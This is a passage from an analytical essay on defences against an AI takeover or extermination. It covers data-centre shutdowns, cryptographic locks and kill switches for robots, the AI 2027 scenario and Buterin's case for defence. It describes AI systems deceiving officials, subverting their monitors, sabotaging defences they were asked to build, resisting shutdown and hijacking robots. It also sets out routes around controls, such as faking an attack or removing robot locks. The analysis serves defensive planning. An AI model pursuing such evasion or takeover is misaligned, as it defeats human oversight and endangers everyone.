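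Gruetzemacher names food, medicine and electricity as priorities but says little about how much of each to store. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which places could withstand a global catastrophe, finds that fuel and medicines quickly run short when trade stops, and warns that cities depend on constant deliveries. Storing food and fuel in many places would reduce that dependence and avoid a single point of failure.

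The review also describes ways to keep some electricity flowing. Engineers can divide a grid into "islands" that run independently, and neighbourhoods can have microgrids with their own generators. Some power stations can start up without electricity from elsewhere, which is called a black start. Grid operators also need backup radios so they can communicate during a restart. In a planned shutdown, engineers could turn equipment off safely and use these methods to restore service, but a nuclear pulse might destroy the large transformers needed to do so.

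Islands would also let a government cut off data centres while supplying hospitals and waterworks. Cutting power to everyone could be ineffective, because many data centres have generators with fuel for a day or more and would keep running the AI after homes lost power. It would be better to disconnect the data centres individually and stop their fuel deliveries. A long, complete power cut would also endanger nuclear power stations, which need electricity to cool their fuel even after the reactors stop.

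Protecting only the most obviously vital industries may not be enough, because factories depend on each other. Jehn and colleagues cite Japan in the Second World War, where losing around 30 percent of industrial capacity cut production by about 80 percent. Planners would have to identify the suppliers that waterworks and drug factories need to keep running.

### Which outcome shutdown and supplies hinder

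A shutdown can interrupt either extermination or disempowerment while it is under way. Like other controls on data centres, it is more reliable against disempowerment, because it cannot stop a disease the AI has already released. But a shutdown works only if the people who must carry it out still obey a human government and that government can take over the services the AI was running.

Cutting the power could make an epidemic worse. In the worked example on pandemics, a power cut that stopped the air filters and lamps would raise R from 0.72 to 1.2, and the outbreak would start growing again. People would also have to leave home to fetch water. In a pandemic, a government would therefore have strong reasons to shut down data centres but keep the rest of the grid working.

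Stored food and medicine reduce deaths from an attack and from the government's own response. They don't stop a pathogen or remove an AI from power. They hinder disempowerment indirectly, by making a shutdown possible and making it harder for an AI to threaten people with hunger. For this to work, local people must control the stores and keep paper records of them. If an AI runs the warehouses and delivery lorries, a large national reserve could add to its power.

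### The danger of killing people for nothing

The main objection to a drastic shutdown is that it could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. García Martínez and colleagues consider mass starvation extremely likely if the world loses its industry and nobody responds effectively. The country that ordered a worldwide shutdown might not suffer most. The United States has enough food to last nearly two years with rationing, even at the lowest point of the year, while the world as a whole has enough for about six months, and many countries depend on imports. American leaders could accept a risk of starvation that people in other countries would bear.

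The shutdown might also come too late. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable AI has escaped but has not yet spread to enough machines to be safe from a shutdown. This is the best time to act, but it is also when leaders have the least evidence. He wants near certainty before a Class 2 shutdown, yet admits that nobody may be able to provide it quickly. In RAND's exercise, officials took a week to establish that AI agents were responsible, and by then the agents had spread around the world. An AI with working robots and its own power supply might benefit from a general shutdown, because people would lose more than it would.

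An AI that wanted to kill people could also try to trigger the shutdown by faking evidence of an attack. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2 because of the harm a false alarm could do. But he suggests operators might need instructions to shut systems down if they lose contact with the authorities. An AI could exploit that rule by cutting the operators' communications, just as it might deceive the commander of a British missile submarine.

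These objections are much weaker against limited shutdowns. If a government can disconnect one data centre within minutes and restore it the next day, it can act on weak evidence and tolerate mistakes. It can also rehearse the shutdown, whereas nobody can safely rehearse cutting power to a whole continent. A government that has prepared only the most drastic option may wait so long for certainty that the AI spreads too far to stop.

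## Human control over robots and automated industry

Nobody can disconnect a data centre if armed machines guard it, and it won't stay disconnected if robots can repair the cable. To guard a building, repair a cable or otherwise act in the physical world, an AI needs robots or people who work for it.

An AI therefore needs physical labour for both extermination and disempowerment. After an extermination, machines would have to do all of it, including self-maintenance, one of the four requirements RAND lists. An AI that ruled people could leave much of the labour to them.

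Robots could also carry out the attack itself. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, another RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) imagine drones and driverless vehicles taking explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the emergency services. About 1 million people live or work in the area. The paper also warns that a single software update may be enough to put millions of robots under an enemy's control.

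### Robots in 2026

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) press release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year, and the IFR forecasts that they will install 806,000 in 2029. Shipments of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, rose 24 percent to almost 250,000, according to the IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026).

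The world has roughly 700 human workers for every industrial robot. Most of these robots are arms fixed in one place that repeat a narrow job, so they could not mend a power line. More versatile machines are improving quickly. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that its model could for the first time control a humanoid robot's whole body, instead of only the upper half.

In November the company reported a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96 percent success. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran.

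General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, then tried the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra fitted a part onto a cart on a conveyor every time. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher.

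GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent over 16 tasks on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each task. GPT-6 Astra had averaged 19.6 percent two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

Progress in robotics has sped up across several tests. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-testing company Playground, covers five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over a year, then to 43 percent in three months. Playground calculates that if this pace holds, the top system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one real-robot benchmark within a year. But three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and robots are still slow and fail at most real-world tasks.

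Repairing a power station would take many steps in a row, so even a low failure rate per step matters. The table shows the chance of completing a job without a failure, if each step succeeds or fails independently.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 13% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A robot that notices a mistake can often try again, so these figures are too pessimistic for harmless errors. Dropping a bracket is usually harmless, unlike dropping a tool into a turbine.

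### When industry could run without people

Cotra's and Lee's forecasts for self-sufficient AI range from under ten years to about fifty. *AI Takeover Failsafes* suggests that robots could maintain solar power with very little human labour in 10 to 20 years, but that chip production without people is decades away. Both estimates are informal guesses with no supporting calculation. If they are right, an AI would for a long time be able to keep its power on but not replace its chips, so it could outlive humanity only for as long as its chips lasted.

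The 2026 results are evidence that dexterity may be a smaller obstacle than Lee thinks. They are weaker evidence about the undocumented knowledge used in chip factories, or about how soon there will be enough robots. If an AI needed 10 million versatile robots, building them at the rate forecast for industrial robots in 2029 would take over 12 years. But the car industry makes about 90 million vehicles a year, and an AI that could convert car factories to make robots might need far less time.

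### Permissions that expire

Gruetzemacher suggests that robots should need regular cryptographic permission from equipment that people control. An official would use a secret key to sign a message with an expiry date. Hardware in the robot would check the signature and cut power to the motors when the date passed. Software could not override the check. The scheme resembles the permits proposed for AI chips. However, a moving machine can't always stop safely where it is. A drone, for example, needs somewhere to land. Vermeer and colleagues want a malfunctioning robot to avoid people first, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go to a safe place to shut down.

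A permission that lasted 24 hours would give an AI up to a day to use robots it had seized, which is long enough for a terrible attack. The time limit would be much better at stopping the AI from running an industry afterwards, because if everyone were dead, nobody could sign a new permission and the robots would stop within a day. Like expiring chip permits, this could deter an AI that wanted to survive.

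Removing the lock must be harder than using the robot. This is harder to achieve for robots than for AI chips, because a chip can check its own permit, while a robot's motors will run with any suitable controller. A technician or an unlocked robot could replace the controller. Manufacturers would have to build the check into each motor's electronics, and even that would only slow the lock's removal.

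The people who sign the robots' daily permissions must also have time to notice that something is wrong. If the world had 20 million versatile robots and each person could check 500 a day, this would take 40,000 people. A government might save money by letting one office approve everything automatically, but an AI could then take control of that office.

Finally, nearly every capable robot must have a lock. If an AI needs 1 million robots to keep itself running, and 95 percent of 20 million robots have locks, the other 1 million are enough. Even 100,000 without locks might be enough if they could build more robots and doubled in number each year, since they would reach 1 million in under four years.

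China would therefore have to take part. It accounted for 59 percent of the industrial robots installed in 2025, and Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of those, according to IFR. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes a five-year plan that relies on robots for economic growth, so China might resist anything that made them less useful. Another country could require locks on the robots it imports to help protect its own streets and factories from hijacked machines. Those locks would not stop an AI from building an industry elsewhere, and Gruetzemacher accepts that many such measures may do little unless countries adopt them worldwide.

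### Cut-offs that no network can override

Factory robots generally have an emergency stop button that cuts power to the motors. The button is a reliable defence if somebody can reach it and its signal travels through a simple wire, but some newer machines send the signal through a computer. Mobile robots are harder to stop because they carry batteries. Many humanoids run for only a few hours per charge, so people could stop a fleet within a day by cutting power to its charging stations, if the robots could not charge elsewhere.

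Physical off switches at large power stations would not stop robots from using small solar panels, and a few panels could keep a humanoid working every day. A solar-powered data centre would be much harder to hide. One that used 100 megawatts around the clock would need roughly 1.25 million ordinary panels, plus batteries for the night. People could see such a site from the air and, unless robots guarded it, cut its cables.

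Factory owners, power companies and charging networks would have to install these switches, and regulators would have to test them. A country can do this without an international agreement. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest fitting every mobile robot with a receiver that can shut it down safely. This would be faster than waiting for batteries to run out, but an AI that obtained the shutdown codes could disable the machines people were using to resist it.

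### Limits on combining advanced AI with capable robots

Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that can move around, use their hands skilfully and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Their suggestions include:

- controlling mobile robots with narrow AI made for a particular job, and banning AGI from their controllers;
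- forbidding AGI to write or install a robot's controller unless a person authorises and supervises it;
- updating software only by cable, at authorised charging stations;
- blocking wireless signals, except for an encrypted channel reserved for authorised people.

These rules support each other. A robot without a powerful onboard computer cannot run an advanced AI itself, but an AI in a data centre could still control it by radio. The limit on computing therefore achieves little without the limit on wireless signals.

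The paper also recommends giving each robot only the abilities its job requires. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. Specialised robots could still run much of a factory, but repairs are unpredictable and often need a machine that can walk, climb and handle unfamiliar parts. Restricting versatile robots would therefore make it harder for an AI to maintain industry without people, even if production were highly automated.

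Developments since the paper appeared have increased the disadvantage of following some of its rules. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra used a cheap robot arm to make a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. If the best robot controllers are general-purpose models, a company that must use narrow AI will have worse robots than a competitor that is free to use general-purpose models. Limits on onboard computing may also become less effective, because a Google DeepMind model described by The Robot Report runs on the robot itself and adapts to a new body with a few hours of data.

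Developers are also training robots' AI models to refuse harmful orders. Google DeepMind tested this with hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as normal ones, and its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 percent of them, up from 82 percent for an earlier model. This helps protect against people who try to trick a robot, but it gives no assurance that a misaligned model won't cause harm without being asked to.

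Governments would have to agree on which combinations to ban, and inspectors would have to check a very large number of machines. Vermeer and colleagues expect some companies to obey the wording of a ban while avoiding its purpose. They find few, if any, broad limits without an economic cost. Narrow bans are probably the cheapest place to start, for example on civilian robots that carry weapons and on robots in military command centres.

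### Keeping some work dependent on people

Industry can't run without people if even one essential job still needs them. Governments could therefore allow most production to be automated but require people to do a few jobs that everything else depends on, such as servicing the machines that print circuits on chips or repairing large transformers. An AI that killed those people would eventually lose its supply of chips or electricity.

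A human-only step is a safeguard only if the AI can't do it. A law that reserves a repair for people doesn't stop an AI from learning it in simulation, so the law would also need to limit the robots and tools that could carry it out. The AI must also be unable to stockpile enough parts to last until it has learned the step. If people must do the step every month to keep a factory running, that gives little protection when the warehouse holds ten years of spares.

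Few companies make the most advanced chip equipment, so a small group of countries could begin with that industry. Many more companies supply power equipment. In both industries, companies would have to give up savings from automation, and governments would have to stop competitors elsewhere from automating the same step.

Human maintainers would be valuable even in a smaller emergency. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots had taken over repair work, there might be too few trained people to restore essential services after a robot attack. Reserving some work for people would preserve repair skills, but it would also keep some people in dangerous or tedious jobs.

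### People as substitutes for robots

The main objection to all these defences is that an AI could use people instead of robots. It could pay them, threaten them or convince them that its cause was good. Some might not know they were working for an AI. *AI Takeover Failsafes* cites Truth Terminal, a chatbot that built up $50 million by influencing an online audience, without formally owning anything. That would pay 1,000 people $50,000 each for a year, which could be enough people to staff several laboratories or replace the controllers in many robots.

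Running an industry would take far more people. An AI that needed 20 million workers and paid each $10,000 a year would spend $200 billion a year on wages. A hidden AI would struggle to raise and spend that much without attracting attention. An AI that already ruled could pay its workers from taxes or force them to work.

| Defence | If people work for the AI | If everyone is dead |
|---|---|---|
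| Expiring permissions | They renew the permissions or remove the locks | The permissions expire and the robots stop |
| Physical cut-offs | They guard the switches | Nobody can use the switches |
| Limits on capable robots | They do what the robots can't | Difficult repairs stop |
| Work reserved for people | They do it | It stops |

Human helpers therefore weaken the defence against disempowerment more than the defence against extermination. They could help the AI prepare for either outcome, for example by handling a pathogen or sabotaging a power station. But after an extermination, no people would be left to work for the AI, so it would have only its machines. Cut-offs are an exception because a living person must use them, unless the power stops automatically when nobody renews it.

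Robot controls still have some value against disempowerment, because an AI without enough robots must rely on human workers and soldiers, who can strike, sabotage its equipment or change sides.

The protection against extermination could also disappear if the AI took power before trying to exterminate people. It might keep people alive for decades and order them to build robots without locks, train those robots to do the reserved jobs and open new chip factories. Once the machines could maintain themselves, the AI would no longer need people.

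## The AI 2027 scenario and Vitalik Buterin's case for defence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known published story of an AI takeover, is told month by month and has two endings. In the "race" ending, the AI first takes power, then gets people to help build its robots, and kills everyone once they are in its way. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in July 2025 with an essay arguing that the people in this ending have implausibly weak defences. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers joined the argument.

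### The race ending

In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the race to build AI. In September 2027 its researchers find signs that its best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's.

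By December, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It wins their trust by giving excellent advice, trading favours and making sure no alarming evidence appears. AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup already, but it waits because people could probably still switch it off. AI 2027 says this is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of keeping control.

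In 2028 officials accept almost everything Agent-5 recommends, and it has subverted the systems that monitor it. It persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI argues in Beijing that the US is doing the same. Both governments create special economic zones run by AI, where human workers follow AI instructions to build factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty, under which a joint successor called Consensus-1 replaces them. Consensus-1 is officially meant to help all of humanity, but it serves the two misaligned AIs.

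Consensus-1 attacks in mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion. It releases a dozen diseases that spread quietly, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

Disempowerment is therefore complete by about the start of 2028, and extermination begins two and a half years later. A summary on the AI 2027 website describes the US government as so captured by the AI that it is very unlikely to shut the AI down. Most people live well in the meantime, with cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income by late 2029, but they have no say in what happens next.

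### Buterin's argument

Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everybody else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, germ-killing lamps and filters.

Buterin suggests that cleaner air might cut disease transmission fourfold. Immediate testing might cut it threefold, because infected people would know to isolate, and a mild boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, near the top of his estimated range of 10 to 20. He concludes that this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

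That holds only near the top of the range. In a population without immunity, a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut brings that down to between 0.7 and 1, but a tenfold cut leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the outbreak still grows. The tests must also detect the disease. If they don't, the cut is only sixfold, and a new disease as contagious as measles would spread quickly.

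Buterin also expects that by 2030 people could wear devices that make and inject treatments for new infections. He accepts that his argument does not cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones, and that a biological war fought with AI would be extremely dangerous in any case. But he thinks a high chance of partial failure could deter even an AI already in a powerful position from attacking.

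These defences depend on three conditions: local authorities that the AI does not control run physical security, the AI cannot disable their systems by hacking, and it cannot talk people out of defending themselves. Buterin thinks the first condition could go either way, depending on whether governments rely on a single supplier or choose local and open-source technology.

Buterin is more optimistic about hacking than many security experts. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many flaws, but if everyone had one, developers could fix the flaws before release. Part of his evidence is a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, reported in a survey that an AI research tool produced. The trend is weak support, because an attacker may need only one remaining flaw. His better argument is that developers can isolate the code that keeps people alive and check it far more thoroughly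 than the rest.

Buterin wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices, is loyal to them and helps them resist persuasion. A Taiwanese app that checks links and rumours is an early example. A superintelligent AI trying to persuade someone would then face a person helped by an AI only slightly less intelligent than itself. Since a few decisions matter most in the scenario, it might be enough to give this help to politicians, civil servants and programmers.

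This is probably Buterin's weakest point, because Agent-5 hardly needs to trick anyone. An analyser that checked Agent-5's advice would usually find it good.

Buterin still wants to slow down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty that covers the most advanced hardware and doesn't exempt armed forces. He also supports alignment research and transparency rules for AI companies. But he considers it risky to race China or to treat open-source AI as bad, because either could help one project get so far ahead that nobody could resist it. He would put more effort into making the world harder to attack and rely less on a dominant power that watches everyone.

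Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about a single dominant AI and agrees with him about open source. But he doesn't think defence should mostly mean protecting potential victims. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible.

### Whether people can trust defences built by AI

Buterin assumes that the defenders have strong AI. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski objects that in the race ending the best AIs all belong to one coalition that would also design the defences. If a defence would hinder a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Another commenter imagines an AI developing filters that stop every virus except the one it plans to release.

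The researcher Tom Davidson thinks people could catch this kind of sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train it to stop.

Kokotajlo doubts that such evidence would settle anything. The AI could visibly fund many defensive projects and neglect only the ones that threatened its plans. Staff would disagree about whether this was treachery or a reasonable difference of opinion. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, thinks pressure from the whole company would have a substantial effect, and Kokotajlo accepts that this would be a different situation. In the scenario, however, the company's leaders trust the AI, so at most a few junior employees would be applying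 pressure.

A defence is much safer from AI sabotage if people can check it without AI. Anyone with a particle counter can test a filter, and a simple filter cannot let one virus through while stopping others of the same size. It is much harder to check a vaccine or the software that looks for new diseases in sequencing data. People could also buy respirators and filters before any AI was capable of sabotaging them.

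Buying equipment early is the best answer to Demski's objection, but it works only for simple equipment. Nobody could build Buterin's loyal analysers until AI was highly capable, and Kokotajlo argues that by then no company in the scenario would have a trustworthy AI nearly as intelligent as Agent-5.

People might also fail to build defences they could have built. Yudkowsky asks why nobody had made an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Buterin acknowledges that his case is stronger if superhuman AI takes longer to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees that a later arrival would leave more time to develop and install defences.

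### Rival AIs as defenders

Buterin's case is more plausible if several companies have leading AIs. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same. If the rate of growth itself rises, the leader pulls away. In *AI 2027*, the rate rises so much that by September 2027 OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. A two-month lead then equals more than eight years of progress at the old pace.

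Kokotajlo fears that even a friendly AI would lose if it were six months behind. Davidson thinks six months might not matter much, because large changes to physical infrastructure take years. The leading AI would need time to build its robots, and defenders could use that time to install their equipment.

Having several AIs helps only if at least one is aligned. Demski points out that companies train their models with similar methods and data, so the models may all be misaligned for the same reason. Suppose each of five companies has a 30 percent chance of building an aligned AI. If these chances are independent, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one company succeeds. But suppose instead there is a 60 percent chance that a shared flaw makes all five models misaligned, and without that flaw each company independently has a 75 percent chance of success. Each company's overall chance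 is still 30 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 40 percent.

If all the AIs are misaligned, they might agree to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't betray the others to people in return for a reward, since people can use legal institutions to make their promises credible. Finnveden favours offering such deals but doubts that people would offer enough. He also thinks people probably couldn't tell which very capable AIs were telling the truth.

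In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*, three American companies are within a month of each other in AI development, and one of them builds an aligned AI. Agent-4 escapes and allies itself with China's leading AI. Together they gain control of weapons in many countries and help terrorists make viruses, but they estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 percent. They therefore offer the aligned AI a deal in which they leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of space. Humanity survives but permanently loses most of its potential. The ending is milder partly because the scenario's author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group.

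The aligned AI in this story has human support and America's larger supply of chips. But it has to obey the law and ask permission, while its enemies lie, hack and help criminals. A defensive AI run by a security company could not legally break into a stranger's computer to delete a hostile AI. One run by the police could act only after a crime, and only within its own country. Governments could relax these rules, but the extra powers would be very dangerous if the defensive AI turned out to be misaligned.

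Byrnes (2022) had already argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that powerful good AIs might fail to stop bad ones, partly because attack can be easier than defence and partly because people might not trust the good ones. An attacker also needs only one method that works, so excellent computer security is little help if the AI can win by using a disease.

### What each measure would have changed

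| Measure | When it would have to act in the race ending | Prevents the loss of control? | Prevents the deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Before China steals Agent-2 in early 2027 | Only by reducing the pressure to race | Only in the same way |
| Stricter rules for using a suspect AI | October 2027 | Quite possibly | Yes, if people keep control |
| Shutdown of data centres | By December 2027 | Probably, if officials order it | Yes, if people keep control |
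| Manual backups and food reserves | By December 2027 | Only by making a shutdown easier to order | Only in the same way |
| Limits on robots | 2028 | No | Delays them, if governments keep the limits |
| Biodefence | Installed before 2028, needed in 2030 | No | Prevents many in the first attack |
| Refuges | Mid-2030 | No | No, because drones find the survivors |

A different voting rule might have done more than any equipment. Only six of the ten committee votes were for continuing to use Agent-4, so a two-thirds requirement would have forced the committee to stop. In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control. In a comment published by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4 gives in too easily in that ending and would probably resist being shut down.

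A shutdown system would not have been enough by itself. In August 2027 government and company officials agree to have one for data centres, but the people in charge are never convinced they need to use it. Better security for model weights would not have contained Agent-5, which has no need to escape. But DeepCent uses the stolen Agent-2, and fear of falling behind DeepCent is a main argument for keeping Agent-4.

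Limits on robots might have kept people alive longer, because in 2028 the AI still depends on human workers. But both governments create the economic zones to waive such rules, so the limits would have lasted only if officials had ignored Agent-5's advice.

Early investment in biodefence could have saved billions of lives without restoring human power. If filters, respirators and early warning had let 90 percent of people survive the attack in 2030, more than 7 billion people would be alive afterwards, but Consensus-1 would still control the armies, factories and media. Kokotajlo accepts that good defences might prevent a single decisive strike, but not that they would win the war. Even if France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to defeat a huge robot army built in the United States and China.

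A serious risk of failure might also have delayed the attack, as Buterin hopes, because Consensus-1 cares so much about reliable success that it waits unusually long before it betrays people. People would have spent the extra years under its rule while it grew stronger.

Biodefence might have done more to protect human power in the scenario with rival AIs, where the hostile AIs use their biological weapons to bargain. If people had been well protected against disease, the aligned AI would have had less reason to give up three-quarters of space.

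## How to divide spending between the two outcomes

One scenario isn't enough to decide how to divide a defence budget, because a measure that fails in one scenario may work well in another. The table compares all seven kinds of measure. A measure has a "strong" effect if it blocks a step that most versions of the attack need. Lead times are rough estimates, counted from December 2026.

| Measure | Effect on extermination | Effect on disempowerment | Lead time | Main weakness |
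|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence | Strong against airborne disease | Moderate: makes threats less frightening | About a year for respirators and filters, over four years for the slowest measures | People may start using it too late |
| Refuges | Moderate, while the AI can't search for long | Slight | Months for border drills, years for bunkers | A leaked list of locations |
| Security of models, chips and data centres | Strong before an attack, weak once a disease is loose | Strong | Six months for a well-prepared company, years for a treaty | Published models and cheaper training |
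| Spreading command | Slight, except for nuclear weapons | Strong | Months for internal rules, years for treaties | One false source can deceive everybody |
| Manual and offline backups | Slight: fewer deaths, but little change in the chance of extinction | Moderate | Weeks for drills, years for new equipment | Skills fade without practice |
| Emergency shutdown and supplies | Strong before an attack, weak once a disease is loose | Strong, if leaders act in time | Months for plans and local stores, years for worldwide coordination | A false alarm could kill millions |
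| Human control over robots | Strong: stops industry running without people | Slight to moderate, because people can do the work | Years | China and other large producers must take part |

These ratings are judgements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little concrete evidence on how well most measures to make society more resilient would work against AI. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but many other measures are new and untested.

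Some of the weaknesses are legal. According to the Belfer Center, the United States does not legally require every private DNA supplier to screen its orders, so an attacker can look for one that doesn't. The country also has no comprehensive, mandatory federal security standards for model weights.

### Defending against whatever is easiest for the AI

One simple rule would be to spend the most on preventing whichever outcome is easier for an AI to bring about. An AI whose abilities grow steadily will be capable of the easier outcome first, and if it succeeds, people may never get to use their defences against the other. Ruling people probably takes less ability than exterminating them, so under this rule most of the money would go to preventing disempowerment.

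However, Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that a rogue AI would find it much harder to overthrow governments by force than many safety researchers suggest. If so, an AI that did not care about its own survival might be able to spread a lethal disease long before it could govern anyone. Under the rule, the money would then move to biodefence.

Steckler would concentrate on nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled AI in military systems. Officials who dismiss takeover stories may still accept remedies for these dangers, and many of those remedies would also make a takeover less likely. This advice is sensible whether extermination or disempowerment is easier for an AI to achieve.

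A more basic fault is that the rule is based only on how easy each outcome is to cause. A doormat is easier to steal than a car, but people spend more on protecting their cars. How much to spend on a defence also depends on how bad the loss would be, whether anyone would try to cause it and whether the money would stop them.

### What the next unit of money buys

The marginal value of a measure is the reduction in expected harm that the next unit of spending buys. For a measure that raises a capability threshold, it is the product of four factors:

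marginal value = harm of the outcome × chance that a capable AI would pursue it × chance that AI capability lies near the threshold × how far a unit of money moves the threshold

The third factor is needed because spending to raise a threshold helps only if the AI's ability falls between the old threshold and the new one. If a defence raises the threshold from 6 to 6.2 on some scale, it stops an AI at 6.1, but an AI at 5 would have failed anyway and an AI at 9 will still succeed.

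As an illustration, suppose AI capability is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 10, so each one-point interval has a 10 percent chance of containing it. The other numbers are also invented.

| | Disempowerment | Extermination |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a capable AI would pursue it | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance that capability lies in any one point of the scale | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Points by which a unit of money raises the threshold | 0.2 | 0.5 |
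| Fall in the chance of the outcome | 1.2 percentage points | 1.0 percentage points |

If the two outcomes are equally bad, the next unit of spending should go to preventing disempowerment. If disempowerment is only 0.8 times as bad as extermination, the gain from preventing it is worth 0.96, and the next unit should go to preventing extermination instead. The two uses are equally valuable when disempowerment is about 0.83 times as bad.

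The thresholds themselves do not appear in this calculation, so which outcome is easier does not matter when capability is spread evenly. It matters only if capability is more likely to lie near one threshold than the other.

Suppose the threshold is 4 for disempowerment and 7 for extermination, and AI is probably fairly weak, with a 15 percent chance for each point below 5 and 5 percent for each point above. The gains are then 1.8 percentage points for disempowerment and 0.5 for extermination, so the simple rule gives the right answer. If AI is probably strong and these chances are reversed, the gains are 0.6 and 1.5. Disempowerment is still easier, but most of the AIs people might face could achieve it even after the extra spending.

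If a measure hinders both outcomes, its gains against each count towards its value. Suppose a unit spent on data centre security raised the disempowerment threshold by 0.15 and the extermination threshold by 0.3. It would do less against each outcome than the measure specialised for that outcome. But its gains of 0.9 and 0.6 points add up to 1.5, which is better than either specialised measure achieves if the outcomes are equally bad.

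### When extermination comes only after takeover

The formula treats the two outcomes as separate attacks, but in many scenarios, including *AI 2027*, the AI kills people only after it has taken power. If the chance of takeover is 20 percent and, as Greenblatt guesses, a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, the chance of extinction following a takeover is 5 percent overall.

| | Takeover | Extinction | Disempowerment with survivors |
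|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| Halve the chance of takeover | 10% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Halve the chance of extinction after a takeover | 20% | 2.5% | 17.5% |

Halving the chance of an AI takeover halves the expected harm from both extinction and disempowerment, whereas halving the chance that a takeover ends in extinction reduces only the harm from extinction, and the people it saves live under the AI. If a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction and disempowerment is half as bad as extinction, halving the chance of takeover is worth five times as much as halving the chance of extinction after one. If disempowerment is 0.8 times as bad, it is worth 17 times as much. Even someone who thought disempowerment harmless would value the two equally.

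The second defence could still be the better use of money if it cost much less. But biodefence and refuges could do little about the industrial expansion that accounts for most of Greenblatt's 25 percent. Even if they eliminated the 5 points that come from the takeover itself, the overall chance of extinction would fall only from 5 percent to about 4 percent.

The case for biodefence is stronger if deaths short of extinction count. In the notes published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25 percent of people on average, excluding cases where industrial expansion causes extinction. With a 20 percent chance of takeover, that is about 340 million expected deaths. If biodefence prevented a tenth of them, it would save 34 million lives on average.

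Failed takeovers could also kill many people. Greenblatt points out that if there are many rogue AIs, it is more likely that at least one would gain from a pandemic. Measures that don't stop a takeover in the long run could still reduce these deaths.

### How bad each outcome is

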